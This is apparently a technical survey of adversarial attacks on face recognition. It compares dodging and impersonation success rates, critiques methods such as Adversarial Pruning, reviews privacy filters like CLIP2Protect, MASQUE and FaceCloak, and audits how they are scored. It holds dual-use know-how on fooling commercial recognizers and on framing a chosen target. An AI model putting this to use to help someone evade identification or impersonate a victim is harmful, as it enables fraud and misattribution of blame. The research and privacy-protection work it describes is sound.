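On the first three systems, dodging succeeded about twice as often as impersonation. Impersonation succeeded more often on the adversarially trained system, although Tremoço and colleagues write that it was harder across all teams. That system was so inaccurate on ordinary photographs that its attack success rates mostly reflect its own mistakes.

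Comparing equal error rates before and after an attack largely separates the attack's effect from mistakes the recognizer already makes. On Gradient Ascent-0, the SI-FGSM dodging attack raised the rate from 12.9% to 15.0%. The rate under the impersonation attack was 12.5%, so that attack had no measurable effect, despite its reported success rate of 10.9%. On the adversarially trained system, dodging raised the rate by about half a percentage point and impersonation by about two. Both effects are small, but the system is too inaccurate to be useful in practice.

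The challenge can't show how much each defense contributed, because every team used a different recognizer and the results don't include those recognizers without their defenses. Team-Roma's blurring may have helped a good deal, or its recognizer may have been better even without it.

Two cruder methods worked better than computed noise, but the organizers used them only for dodging. Drawing a grid of black lines over the face succeeded in 54% to 73% of cases, and changing the most significant bits of the pixel values succeeded in 82% to nearly 100%. Both methods visibly damage the image, and they are of little use for impersonation because random damage doesn't make a face resemble a particular person.

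A separate part of the challenge tested software for detecting altered photographs. The winning detector missed 0.2% of the altered photographs and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the ordinary ones. Tremoço and colleagues don't give separate results for dodging and impersonation, and the attacks weren't designed to fool the detectors.

### Commercial services since RobFR

*Face-Off* repeated its attacks on Face++, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Rekognition some time later, and the attacks still transferred to all three. The paper concluded in 2020 that the providers had added no effective protection, but all three may have changed their models since.

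Recent tests of commercial services often report only impersonation. *Flux-Guard* (2026) sent altered photographs to Face++ and Aliyun and averaged each service's confidence that they matched the target. *SIDeR* used the same kind of score, from 0 to 100, for 100 randomly selected images. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) counts successful impersonations within 5 to 30 login attempts, which is closer to what a real attacker would face, but it also leaves out dodging.

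An average confidence score doesn't determine the impersonation success rate. If a service declares a match above 75, an average of 70 could mean that every photograph scored 70 and failed, or that half scored 95 and succeeded and half scored 45 and failed. The average also doesn't show whether the altered photographs still match the people in them.

An evaluator could test both goals without access to a service's model. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) describes a suite that needs neither white-box access nor a new search for each system, so an operator could repeat the test after every update. Impersonation tests like those in *Flux-Guard* and *SIDeR* could add the missing dodging result with one more query per image, which would compare the altered photograph with another photograph of the same person.

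## Impersonations that still match the person who made them

Most researchers who build an image to impersonate a victim compare it only with the victim's photograph. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, by Fengfan Zhou and colleagues, also compares it with the attacker's own photograph. They reason that an attacker who passes as somebody else doesn't want the same image to identify her later as the culprit. This can happen only if the system or an investigator has her face on file.

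### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues took pairs of photographs of different people and altered the first photograph in each pair to match the second. The main tests used Labeled Faces in the Wild and CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity portraits. Each attack had a perturbation budget of 10 and ran for up to 200 steps of size 1. The team used each of three recognizers, IR152, FaceNet and MobileFace, as the surrogate in turn and tested the resulting images on all three. They repeated this with seven published attack methods.

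The match thresholds were chosen to give a false accept rate of 0.001 on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The same thresholds were used for the other datasets, so the false accept rate on CelebA-HQ may not be 0.001.

One of the seven methods, DI, randomly transforms the image before each gradient calculation. The table gives its results on Labeled Faces in the Wild, using MobileFace as the surrogate and only the impersonation loss. The last column is the share of successful impersonations that still matched the attacker.

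| Recognizer | Impersonation | Dodging | Double matches among successful impersonations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace (surrogate) | 100% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| FaceNet | 32.9% | 18.2% | 75.7% |
| IR152 | 18.4% | 2.2% | 95.6% |

On MobileFace, nearly every image matched the victim and no longer matched the attacker. On FaceNet and IR152, impersonation succeeded in 25.6% of cases on average, and most of the successful images matched both people. With the other six methods, an even larger share of successful impersonations matched both people, at 84% to 97% on FaceNet and 96% to 99% on IR152.

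These percentages are enough to work out what happened to every image. The next table does this for 1,000 images.

| Outcome | MobileFace | FaceNet | IR152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches only the victim | 992 | 80 | 8 |
| Matches both | 8 | 249 | 176 |
| Matches only the attacker | 0 | 569 | 802 |
| Matches neither | 0 | 102 | 14 |

An attacker who wants to pass as the victim without being recognized herself succeeds in 8% of cases on FaceNet and 0.8% on IR152, well below the separate success rates for dodging and impersonation. More than half of the successful dodges on FaceNet matched neither person, so they failed as impersonations.

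Images that matched the victim were more likely to have stopped matching the attacker than images that did not match the victim. The rates were 24% and 15% on FaceNet, and about 4% and 2% on IR152. Some images transfer better than others, and those do better at both impersonation and dodging.

### Why double matches appear mostly after transfer

Zhou and colleagues argue that this result occurs because an image computed on the surrogate ends up close to the edge of the victim's region. Another recognizer has its edges in different places, so the image may fall inside the victim's region there while still inside the attacker's.

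This explanation doesn't fit their results on the surrogate very well. The impersonation loss keeps pulling the embedding towards the victim after a match, and 99.2% of the images had moved far enough on MobileFace to leave the attacker's region. They were probably deep inside the victim's region by then. A simpler explanation is that only part of the movement transfers to other recognizers. With a cosine threshold of 0.3 and two people at right angles, as in the earlier example, an image whose embedding turns 80 degrees towards the victim on the surrogate matches only the victim, but if it turns just 30 degrees on another recognizer, it matches both people.

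Differences between the recognizers support this. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* lists cosine thresholds for recognizers with the same three names, at a looser false accept rate of 1% on aligned faces. These thresholds correspond to angles of about 62 degrees for FaceNet, 73 for MobileFace and 80 for IR152. An attack has to rotate an image's embedding by that much before the image stops matching its original. The angles would be smaller at a false accept rate of 0.1%, but IR152 would probably still require the largest rotation, which would help explain its dodging rate of 2.2%.

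Impersonation succeeded less often on IR152 than on FaceNet, even though IR152's wide match region should also make impersonation easy. A stranger's embedding at right angles to the target's would be only about 10 degrees outside that region. Changes computed on MobileFace therefore seem to turn IR152's embeddings very little, often by less than 10 degrees.

An impersonation image can match both the target and the attacker even on the surrogate model used to compute it. When IR152 was the surrogate, images computed with BSR, a method that shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture, dodged IR152 itself in only 52.4% of cases on Labeled Faces in the Wild and 48.5% on CelebA-HQ. An attack with full access to a recognizer can change an image enough that it no longer matches the attacker, but it may not do so if its loss doesn't account for the attacker.

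### Adding the two losses

The obvious remedy is to put both goals into one objective. With $x$ as the attacker's original photograph, $x'$ as the altered one and $v$ as the victim's, Zhou and colleagues minimize

$$L = \lambda \, D(x', v) - D(x', x)$$

where $D$ is again the squared distance between embeddings and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much impersonation counts. In terms of cosine similarity, the objective is

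$$L = -2\left(\lambda \, c_v - c_x\right) + 2(\lambda - 1)$$

where $c_v$ is the similarity to the victim and $c_x$ the similarity to the original. One of their tests used a weight of 6. At that setting, raising the similarity to the victim by 0.1 is worth as much as lowering the similarity to the attacker by 0.6, so the software still spends most of its effort on impersonation.

Impersonation and dodging can conflict at individual pixels, even though they seem compatible in the embedding space, where moving towards a victim at right angles to the attacker also means moving away from the attacker. If raising a pixel's value would increase the similarity to both people, impersonation requires raising it and dodging requires lowering it. The goal with the larger weighted slope determines the direction of the change, which works against the other goal. The budget prevents the software from compensating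 with a larger change elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues report that, on recognizers other than the surrogate, giving more weight to either dodging or impersonation reduces success at the other. But in their tests, the first increase in dodging weight from zero did not reduce impersonation success. With MobileFace as the surrogate, adding the dodging loss raised dodging from 18.2% to 26.5% on FaceNet and from 2.2% to 3.9% on IR152, while average impersonation on the two went from 25.6% to 26.0%.

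### Replacing the weakest changes

Their own method, Adversarial Pruning, tries to improve dodging further without giving up impersonation. It has three stages:

1. The software computes an altered image with the summed loss.
2. It ranks the changes to all pixel values by size and sets the smallest ones back to zero.
3. It runs the attack again with a lower weight on impersonation, but may now alter only the values that it has just reset.

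The strongest changes from the first stage stay as they were, so the image should keep most of its resemblance to the victim. The new changes favor dodging.

Zhou and colleagues justify removing the smallest changes with a linear model of the recognizer. If the network multiplied its input by a matrix $W$, a change $\delta$ to the image would move the output by $W\delta$, and

$$\lVert W\delta \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert$$

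The size of a pixel's change limits how much it can affect the output. This limit ignores differences in sensitivity between pixels, so a small change at a sensitive pixel could still matter more than a large one elsewhere. The way the attack updates pixels may better explain why the ranking works. Each step moves a pixel value by 1, up to a total change of 10. If a value is still close to its starting point after many steps, the steps up and down have probably canceled out, which suggests that neither direction consistently helped the attack.

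A separate test supports the ranking. Its rates for the finished method are somewhat lower than in the main tests because its settings differ. When Zhou and colleagues reset the smallest 20% of the changes, the dodging rate on FaceNet fell only from 26.5% to 24.8%. When they reset a random 20% instead, it fell to 4.4%, and the average impersonation rate fell from 26.0% to 15.1%. In another test, dodging first improved and then declined as they reset a larger share, because resetting too much undoes what the first stage achieved.

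The same set of tests includes a weaker comparison. Zhou and colleagues argue that continuing the attack with a lower weight on impersonation would improve dodging but worsen impersonation. In the experiment meant to support this, however, they report raising the weight from 6 to 12, which pulls the image even harder towards the victim. As one would expect from that change, dodging didn't improve. Unless the two numbers are a misprint, the experiment doesn't test the alternative they describe.

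### How much the remedy adds

In the main test with DI and MobileFace, the full method raised dodging from 18.2% to 36.4% on FaceNet and from 2.2% to 7.3% on IR152. Part of that improvement came from the summed loss alone. The table separates that part from the rest and also includes DA, an existing method for attacking several tasks at once that combines the losses differently.

| Attack | Dodging on FaceNet | Dodging on IR152 | Average impersonation on both |
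|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation loss only | 18.2% | 2.2% | 25.6% |
| Summed loss | 26.5% | 3.9% | 26.0% |
| Summed loss with pruning | 36.4% | 7.3% | 26.6% |
| DA | 35.6% | 11.0% | 37.4% |
| DA with pruning | 44.9% | 17.5% | 37.8% |

Adding the dodging loss accounts for 8.3 of the 18.2 points gained on FaceNet, and pruning for the other 9.9. DA without pruning did about as well on FaceNet as the summed loss with pruning, and clearly better on IR152 and at impersonation. An attacker would therefore gain at least as much from a better way of combining the losses as from pruning. Pruning also improved DA's results, so an attacker can benefit from using both.

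Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with a loss based on cosine similarity. For embeddings of length 1, its gradient is half that of the original loss, so each step has the same sign and the attack should behave identically apart from DI's random transformations. Yet the dodging rate fell from 18.2% to 16.1% for the impersonation loss alone on FaceNet, and rose from 36.4% to 39.7% for the full method. If the settings were otherwise the same, chance alone can shift these rates by two or three points. Pruning raised them by more than that. The impersonation rates varied by up to 0.4 points, so the rise from 26.0% to 26.6% is better described as no loss than as an improvement.

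Most dodging rates remained low after transfer. Across the seven methods and six pairings of a surrogate with a different recognizer, pruning with the summed loss raised average dodging from 4.7% to 13.2% on Labeled Faces in the Wild and from 3.2% to 9.5% on CelebA-HQ. No combination exceeded 37.5%. Rates depended heavily on the pairing. Images computed on MobileFace dodged FaceNet in 22.6% of cases on average, but IR152 in only 3.8%.

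A stronger starting attack improves some of these results. Zhou and colleagues tried their method with Sibling-Attack, which uses a surrogate trained on face recognition and a related task. On another face dataset, the dodging rate rose from 45.9% to 54.9% on FaceNet, but only from 2.1% to 4.7% on MobileFace.

The main results list dodging and impersonation separately, so they don't show how often the finished method achieves both with the same image, which was its purpose. For DI on IR152, the rate of achieving both can't exceed the dodging rate of 7.3%. It was 0.8% before the remedy, so the improvement could be large, or it could be small if many of the additional dodges match neither person.

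### The photograph used to count a dodge

Zhou and colleagues compare the altered image with its own original both in the dodging loss and when they count successful dodges. One advantage is that a recognizer's ordinary mistakes can't inflate the dodging rate, because an unaltered photograph always matches itself.

But a real system would rarely have that exact photograph on file, and the earlier angle calculation showed that a different reference photograph can make dodging much easier. The rates of 18.2% and 2.2% may therefore be far too low for an ordinary system, and double matches may make up a smaller share of successful impersonations there than 76% to 96%.

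A gallery with several photographs of the attacker has the opposite effect, because she must avoid matching any of them. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* tests this with a strong dodging attack on CelebA-HQ faces. The attack succeeded about 98% of the time against the photograph it had altered. It succeeded every time when it had to avoid matching one to nine other photographs of the person, although the thresholds were also different. Both rates are at or near 100%, so they are little guide to weaker, transferred attacks such as those of Zhou and colleagues.

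More relevant evidence comes from *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), which describes a patch designed to make its wearer match a chosen target. It reports average similarities to the wearer, the target and random other people. The similarity to the wearer was below 100% even without a patch, so the comparison must have used other photographs of the wearer.

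| Recognizer | Patch | Similarity to wearer | Similarity to target | Similarity to random people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | no | 75% | 18% | 20% |
| FaceNet | yes | 69% | 48% | 22% |
| ResNet50 | no | 85% | 66% | 68% |
| ResNet50 | yes | 76% | 77% | 66% |

On FaceNet, the patch raised the similarity to the target by 30 points and lowered the similarity to the wearer by only 6. The average patched image was still much closer to its wearer than to the target, even though 27% of attempts counted as successful impersonations. This pattern produces double matches, and here it appears with a different photograph as the reference. On ResNet50, where random people already have a similarity of 68%, the patched images were about equally close to the wearer and the target. These averages cover all images, so they don't show how many successful impersonations also matched the wearer.

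### Attacks since 2024 that pursue both goals

*Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) also builds both goals into one attack. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to redraw the attacker's face, and trains a small add-on to the generator for each pair of attacker and target. A mask limits the changes to the parts of the face that recognizers rely on most. One part of the loss pulls the new face's embedding towards the target, another rewards movement in the direction from attacker to target, and a third penalizes similarity to the attacker to keep the result from "snapping back" to the original identity.

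The attack doesn't cap individual pixel changes, so it has more room to satisfy both goals than Zhou and colleagues had with their budget of 10. Ahmadieh and Karimian report an average success rate of 85.9% on four recognizers, but they count any image that matches the target as a success, even if it still matches the attacker. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the third part of the loss works. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2025) also defines success only by a match with the victim.

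Researchers who want to protect people from recognition have paid more attention to this problem. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) reports that earlier privacy tools built for impersonation protect only weakly when tested on dodging. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) notes that someone searching for the original person could look at the two closest matches instead of one.

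## Privacy filters for published photographs

A privacy filter is software that alters a person's photographs before she posts them so that face recognizers cannot link them to her. The photographs should still look natural, and her friends should still recognize her. She needs a dodging attack, which keeps a recognizer from matching the photograph to her, but many filters use an impersonation attack, which makes it match another face. The altered photograph may then match both faces.

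With a privacy filter, the person altering the image is protecting herself against possible misuse by the recognizer's operator. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that she can rarely inspect the service that will process her photograph, so the filter has to rely on surrogate models. She also gets only one attempt, because once the picture is posted she can no longer respond if the operator compresses it, tries to remove her changes or switches to a newer recognizer.

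### Filters from Fawkes to DiffAM

Fawkes (2020) alters the photographs that a recognizer stores or learns from. *FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a kind of poisoning. If a company trains its recognizer on a user's altered photographs, the recognizer learns the wrong features for her and fails to identify her in a new, unaltered picture. Fawkes moves the embeddings of her photographs towards those of a different person, while LowKey (2021) moves them away from the originals. Fawkes performed poorly in the *FairDeFace* tests, even at strong settings.

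Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar (2023) object in *CLIP2Protect* that a user often has no access to a recognizer's training data or gallery. She may not need that access if the company collects her altered photographs itself. But one unaltered photograph in the gallery, perhaps an old one or one a friend posted, can undo the protection.

Later filters mostly alter the photograph that an operator will try to identify. In *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) presented TIP-IM, which adds faint noise that moves the embedding towards a target. It can choose the most effective of several targets. They report a protection rate of over 95% in open-set tests.

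Because noise can leave visible traces, *Protecting Facial Privacy* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) hides the changes in makeup. Its filter, AMT-GAN, copies makeup from a reference photograph onto the user's face while moving the face's embedding towards a target. Hu and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier methods on commercial services from Face++, Aliyun and Microsoft. In tests by Shamshad and colleagues, AMT-GAN's photographs matched the target in 52.8% of cases on average. The filter takes less than a second per photograph but needs about 13 hours of retraining for every new target. *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2023) also combines makeup with an arbitrarily chosen target. Its results look better on women because its training photographs were unbalanced.

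Shamshad and colleagues criticized this reliance on impersonation. They wrote that a user really wants dodging, so that photographs of her from different sites do not match each other. Their own filter, CLIP2Protect, nevertheless keeps a target. Its adversarial loss is

$$L = D(x', v) - D(x', x) = c_x - c_v$$

where $D$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity, $v$ is the target's photograph, and $c_x$ and $c_v$ are the altered photograph's similarities to the original and to the target. Apart from a constant factor, this is Zhou and colleagues' summed loss with equal weights.

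The software first finds a code from which StyleGAN, a network that generates faces, can reproduce the user's photograph. It then adjusts the code to lower the loss, while a text prompt such as "red lipstick" steers the change towards makeup. It does not change the parts of the code that control pose and face shape, so that people still recognize the user.

In verification at a false accept rate of 1%, the altered photographs matched the target in 64.9% of cases on average. In separate dodging tests, Shamshad and colleagues found that the altered photographs failed to match another photograph of the user in 80.4% of cases. The gap between dodging and impersonation was much larger in a gallery search. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the nearest stored face belonged to someone other than the user in 82.2% of cases, but to the target in only 23.4%.

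On CelebA-HQ, impersonation succeeded in 61.6% of verification tests and 18.2% of searches. Impersonation is harder in a search because the altered photograph must be closer to the target than to any other stored photograph, including the user's own. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, when the search returned five names instead of one, dodging succeeded in 58.5% of cases and impersonation in 51.1%.

*DiffAM* (2024) returned to impersonation. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and first learns to remove makeup so that it can add a reference makeup style more precisely. *Phantom* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reproduces DiffAM's published impersonation rates of 75.8% on CelebA-HQ and 80.0% on LADN, a collection of photographs for makeup research.

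### Who gets the blame

In *MASQUE*, Kwon and Zhang (2025) argue that privacy filters should aim for dodging. Their first reason, which follows from the double matches that Zhou and colleagues found, is that looking like the target doesn't help a user who still matches her own stored photograph.

Their second reason is the danger to the target. Someone could choose a target and post photographs of herself doing something illegal, altered so that recognizers identify the target as the suspect. Dodging doesn't let her choose who gets blamed.

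But dodging can also accidentally shift blame to someone else when a search must return a match. The 2020 version of the TIP-IM paper gives a related reason for using targets, which is to keep recognizers from mistaking altered photographs for photographs of arbitrary people.

Using a synthetic face or a consenting volunteer as the target would largely answer the objection that the filter could frame the target. Neither fully protects bystanders, though, because a search can still return a real person's name if the target isn't in the gallery.

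Using the same target for every photograph can also make the altered photographs match each other. If two photographs' embeddings are each 30 degrees from the target, they are at most 60 degrees apart, which is a match at a threshold of 72.5 degrees. An operator could then link a user's accounts without knowing her name, which Shamshad and colleagues wanted to prevent. Photographs of different users with the same target could match too.

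### How MASQUE works

MASQUE needs no target. It uses Stable Diffusion and first works out how the generator can reproduce the user's photograph. It then generates the picture again with a makeup prompt, and a mask confines the change to the relevant part of the face, such as the lips. In the later steps, it also lowers the loss

$$L = 0.1 \, \cos(f(x'), f(r)) + \text{LPIPS}(x', x)$$

where $r$ is a second photograph of the user, called the guide. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two images look. The first term therefore moves the altered face away from the user's identity, while the second keeps the picture close to the original.

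Kwon and Zhang use a guide because reproducing the original photograph, as the generator must, conflicts with pushing the embedding away from it. In one test on FaceNet, dodging succeeded in 66% of verification cases when the guide was a different photograph of the user, compared with 50% when it was a mirror image of the original and 40% when it was the original itself. A user therefore needs at least two different photographs of herself to get the best results.

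### Testing the filters on dodging

Kwon and Zhang randomly selected 100 people from CelebA-HQ and 100 from VGG-Face2-HQ, another collection of high-quality faces. They used three photographs of each person: one to alter, one as a guide and one for the recognizer's gallery. They tested four recognizers (IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace), and for each test they computed the changes using the other three. The table gives dodging rates averaged over the recognizers and both collections.

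| Filter | Identification | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.75% | 12.38% |
| CLIP2Protect, impersonation mode | 29.92% | 18.88% |
| AMT-GAN | 39.03% | 32.13% |
| CLIP2Protect, dodging mode | 46.67% | 34.25% |
| DiffAM | 58.88% | 48.75% |
| TIP-IM | 66.38% | 49.63% |
| MASQUE without a guide | 76.17% | 72.00% |
| MASQUE with one guide | 85.50% | 84.92% |

MASQUE's identification rate of 85.50% may be slightly wrong, because the eight results it is based on average 86.67%, but MASQUE ranks first with either figure.

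The paper's formula for verification has a more obvious mistake. It counts a dodge as successful when the cosine similarity to the user's stored photograph is above the threshold, which would be a match. The reversed inequality looks like a misprint that didn't affect the results. Most unaltered photographs should match their owner, and their reported dodging rate is 12.38%, whereas the printed formula would give about 88%.

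Comparing different filters doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the filters also change the image in different ways. TIP-IM and DiffAM both aim at a target, and both did better than CLIP2Protect in dodging mode. Comparing CLIP2Protect's two modes isolates the objective better. Averaged over both collections, its success rate was higher in dodging mode than in the other mode, by about 17 percentage points in identification and about 15 in verification. The next table shows each collection separately.

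| Photographs and test | Unaltered | Impersonation mode | Dodging mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, identification | 17.0% | 36.9% | 71.2% |
| CelebA-HQ, verification | 6.0% | 14.8% | 45.3% |
| VGG-Face2-HQ, identification | 18.5% | 22.9% | 22.2% |
| VGG-Face2-HQ, verification | 18.8% | 22.9% | 23.3% |

The choice of objective made a large difference on CelebA-HQ, but on VGG-Face2-HQ neither mode of CLIP2Protect did much better than leaving the photographs alone. Other methods could protect the VGG-Face2-HQ photographs, with TIP-IM reaching 61% in identification and DiffAM 57%, so the problem was something about CLIP2Protect or how Kwon and Zhang ran it. The strong evidence that a dodging objective protects users better is therefore limited to CelebA-HQ.

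Other teams report fairly similar dodging rates for CLIP2Protect in identification on CelebA-HQ. Shamshad and colleagues measured 77.7% in their own test and Kim and colleagues measured about 86%, compared with 71.2% here. In verification, however, Shamshad and colleagues reported 80.8% on CelebA-HQ, far above Kwon and Zhang's 45.3%, so these rates depend heavily on how each team runs and scores the test.

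### Why a target can help

An embedding can move away from the user's face in many directions, some of which spoil the picture. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) first considered a loss that pulls the embedding towards a target and pushes it away from the user. They found that the push often caused visible artifacts, so they kept the pull and replaced the push with one based on the image generator's internal features, which damaged the picture less.

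Phantom, a filter by Kim and colleagues, uses a target face only to set the direction of its changes. It makes the target by redrawing the user's own face with the same pose and style but a slightly different identity. The two faces should then differ mostly in identity, so lighting and expression have less influence on the changes. The loss gives twice as much weight to moving away from the user's identity as to approaching the target.

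Moving the photograph's embedding to that of the redrawn face would not be enough to protect the user, because the redrawn face is too similar to her own. Its average cosine similarity to the original is 0.50, which is above all four recognizers' match thresholds (0.17 to 0.41). Most of the protection must therefore come from moving the embedding away from the user's own.

With a synthetic target, Phantom prevented a correct top match in 95.0% of searches on CelebA-HQ. The rate was 94.7% when the same real person's face was the target for every photograph, so the synthetic target made almost no difference to protection. It did improve the pictures, lowering their FID, a measure of how much a set of images differs statistically from real ones, from 21.3 to 18.7. In a separate test with no target, protection was 97.4% and the FID was 24.6. If that test used the same recognizers, the target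 mainly made the pictures look better.

Phantom's results also suggest that impersonation needs a milder change than dodging. The FID fell to 14.0 with a chosen person as the target and no push away from the user. This is an advantage for a user who cares how her pictures look, provided the milder change still protects her.

### Protection against deepfakes

Kim and colleagues designed Phantom mainly against face swaps, in which software takes the identity from one photograph and puts it into another picture. They count the filter as successful when a recognizer fails to match the resulting deepfake to the user. The table gives their results for three face-swapping programs on CelebA-HQ.

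| Filter | UniFace | INSwapper | SimSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAM | 32.2% | 25.8% | 46.0% |
| AMT-GAN | 45.8% | 39.5% | 61.4% |
| TIP-IM | 44.1% | 59.3% | 74.4% |
| CLIP2Protect | 68.3% | 58.0% | 79.8% |
| Phantom | 96.1% | 84.9% | 96.4% |

DiffAM has a high impersonation rate on ordinary photographs but gave the least protection after a face swap. Before the swap, it prevented a correct top match in about 68% of searches in the same study. Kim and colleagues conclude that making a face more similar to a target's doesn't ensure that it differs enough from the user's. The swap probably also accounts for part of the loss, because face-swapping programs separate a face's identity from its style and may discard makeup.

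The success rates also measure harm only indirectly. A deepfake usually has to convince people, who may still recognize the user in a picture that a recognition model fails to match.

### One mask from a single photograph

Most of these filters need a separate calculation for every picture. CLIP2Protect takes about 70 seconds per photograph on a high-end graphics processor. In *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) instead compute one mask of faint noise per person, which can be added to any later photograph of that person almost instantly. They also note that makeup filters may not suit people who don't wear makeup. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026) avoids makeup by editing the face's emotional expression instead.

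Earlier methods for making a personal mask needed many photographs of the user. Yahn and colleagues' filter, FaceCloak, needs only one. A generator turns it into a small set of synthetic photographs, typically eight, with different poses, expressions and lighting. The software then looks for a mask $\delta$ that works on all of them by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \lVert f(s_i + \delta) - f(g_{\text{far}}) \rVert_2 - \lVert f(s_i + \delta) - f(g_{\text{near}}) \rVert_2 \Big)$$

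where $s_i$ are the $n$ synthetic photographs, and $g_{\text{far}}$ and $g_{\text{near}}$ are the gallery faces least and most similar to the user's. The mask therefore moves her towards a very different person and away from a similar one. The distant face gives the software a fixed direction, as in an impersonation, but Yahn and colleagues count any wrong identification as a success.

In tests on six recognizers, FaceCloak's masks prevented a correct top match in 85.4% to 88.3% of cases on average, depending on the surrogate, compared with 76.8% to 81.7% for the best earlier method of making personal masks. They kept the user out of the top five matches in 79.3% to 83.2% of cases.

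If a user reuses one mask across photographs, an operator who estimates it from several of them could try to subtract it from the others. Zhang and colleagues write that claims of protection fail most often against operators who know about the filter and adapt to it.

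## An audit of how privacy filters are scored

A privacy filter can fail even against an operator unaware of it, if the operator prepares photographs differently from the researchers who tested the filter. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, a 2026 preprint by Tunahan Parlayıcı, Erchan Aptoula and Yücel Saygın, audits the tests behind thirteen methods published from 2021 to 2026, including TIP-IM, AMT-GAN, CLIP2Protect and DiffAM. Most of these tests feed the recognizer images that a deployed system never would, which usually makes dodging seem more effective than it is. Most also use match thresholds that are too low for such images, which makes dodging seem less effective and impersonation more effective.

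The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and none of the audited teams appears to have published a reply. MASQUE, Phantom and FaceCloak are not among the thirteen audited methods, so their scores may or may not contain the same errors.

### What the recognizer receives

A deployed system aligns a face by shifting, rotating and scaling the picture until five landmarks fit a fixed template, and then crops it. Of the thirteen methods, only TIP-IM, one of the two oldest, did this before scoring. Seven gave the recognizer the whole photograph, shrunk to its input size, although one of these used a dataset of already aligned faces. Four cropped the photograph to a detector's box without aligning it, and one didn't document its procedure. Parlayıcı and colleagues read the evaluation code for ten methods. The other three had no public evaluation code, so the audit relies on their attack code or papers.

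One 2025 method used a detector's box to test impersonation and the whole photograph to test dodging, so its success rates for the two goals are not comparable.

To measure the effect on dodging, Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same altered files twice, once as whole photographs and once after alignment. They set a separate threshold for each version at a false accept rate of 1%. They used two attacks, the momentum method of Dong and colleagues with a budget of 16, and SSM-Attack, which gives each pixel its own budget and puts most of the change on the face. The table averages the dodging rates over four recognizers, each attacked with changes computed on the other three. FFHQ is another collection of high-quality face photographs.

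| Attack | Photographs | Whole photograph | Aligned crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | FFHQ | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Momentum | CelebA-HQ | 72.3% | 34.3% |
| SSM-Attack | FFHQ | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| SSM-Attack | CelebA-HQ | 97.8% | 89.3% |

Parlayıcı and colleagues also wrote SSM-Attack, so they have an interest in how it compares. SSM-Attack may change some pixels by up to about 26, so its lead over the momentum attack is not a fair measure of the two methods. But the correction lowers their own attack's score too, and their main evidence is that the momentum attack's score falls much further. The size of that fall depends on how they prepared the surrogates. The momentum attack lost 56% of its dodging success on FFHQ in the main test, but 36% when they recomputed the loss with each surrogate's own published preprocessing.

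*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that the front end matters. The study attacked and tested the same ArcFace network and changed only the detector that cropped the face. LowKey dodged in 100% of cases when the attack and the system both used the Centerface detector, but in 22% when the system used OpenCV's detector. The loss was small between detectors that draw similar boxes. For example, changes computed with MTCNN still succeeded in 99% of cases with RetinaFace.

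Alignment, which Croft and colleagues did not study, seems to remove most of the difference between detectors. In the audit, replacing MTCNN with RetinaFace before alignment changed the average dodging rate by less than 2 points for both attacks.

A detector's box did not give results between those for the whole photograph and an aligned crop, although Parlayıcı and colleagues had expected it to. On one newer recognizer, the momentum attack succeeded on 74.7% of whole photographs, 20.0% of aligned crops and only 10.0% of boxes.

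### A shifted grid and a changed scale

The momentum attack fails after alignment mainly because its noise is too fine. Suppose shrinking a photograph keeps every second pixel, and an attack adds 16 to the kept pixels and subtracts 16 from the dropped ones. The recognizer receives a change of +16 at every pixel. With the same file, a system that starts one pixel further along would give its recognizer a change of −16 at every pixel.

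Real resizing blends neighboring pixels, but the problem is similar. The test photographs are 256 pixels wide, and three of the four recognizers take images 112 pixels wide, so the sampling points are about 2.3 pixels apart. Parlayıcı and colleagues moved these points by half that distance without changing the scale or crop. On the recognizer IR152, the momentum attack's dodging rate fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. SSM-Attack lost at most 3.5 points on any of the four recognizers, because more of its change is in broad patches that each span many pixels.

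SSM-Attack loses protection for a different reason, which is that its broad patches survive the move to a new grid but end up the wrong size. Alignment resizes a region about 199 pixels wide to the same 112 pixels, so the face reaches the recognizer 1.28 times larger than in the whole photograph. On IR152, SSM-Attack dodged in 95.3% of cases on the new grid at the original scale, 71.0% at 1.28 times that scale and 52.3% at 1.47 times. The momentum attack had already lost nearly all its success on the new grid, so changing the scale made little further difference.

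When Parlayıcı and colleagues added the steps of the front end one at a time, resampling weakened the momentum attack by 26.6 points and SSM-Attack by 9.5. Cropping weakened them by only 4.7 and 0.4 points, even though it discards about 39% of the photograph and any changes there.

The changes also moved the detector's landmarks by about 2.6 pixels on average, and the resulting misalignment helped both attacks slightly. When Croft and colleagues ran the detector again on photographs altered by LowKey, the shift weakened the attack instead, and the average similarity to the original rose from −0.58 to −0.30. LowKey had computed its changes for the original box, so any movement of the box made them less effective.

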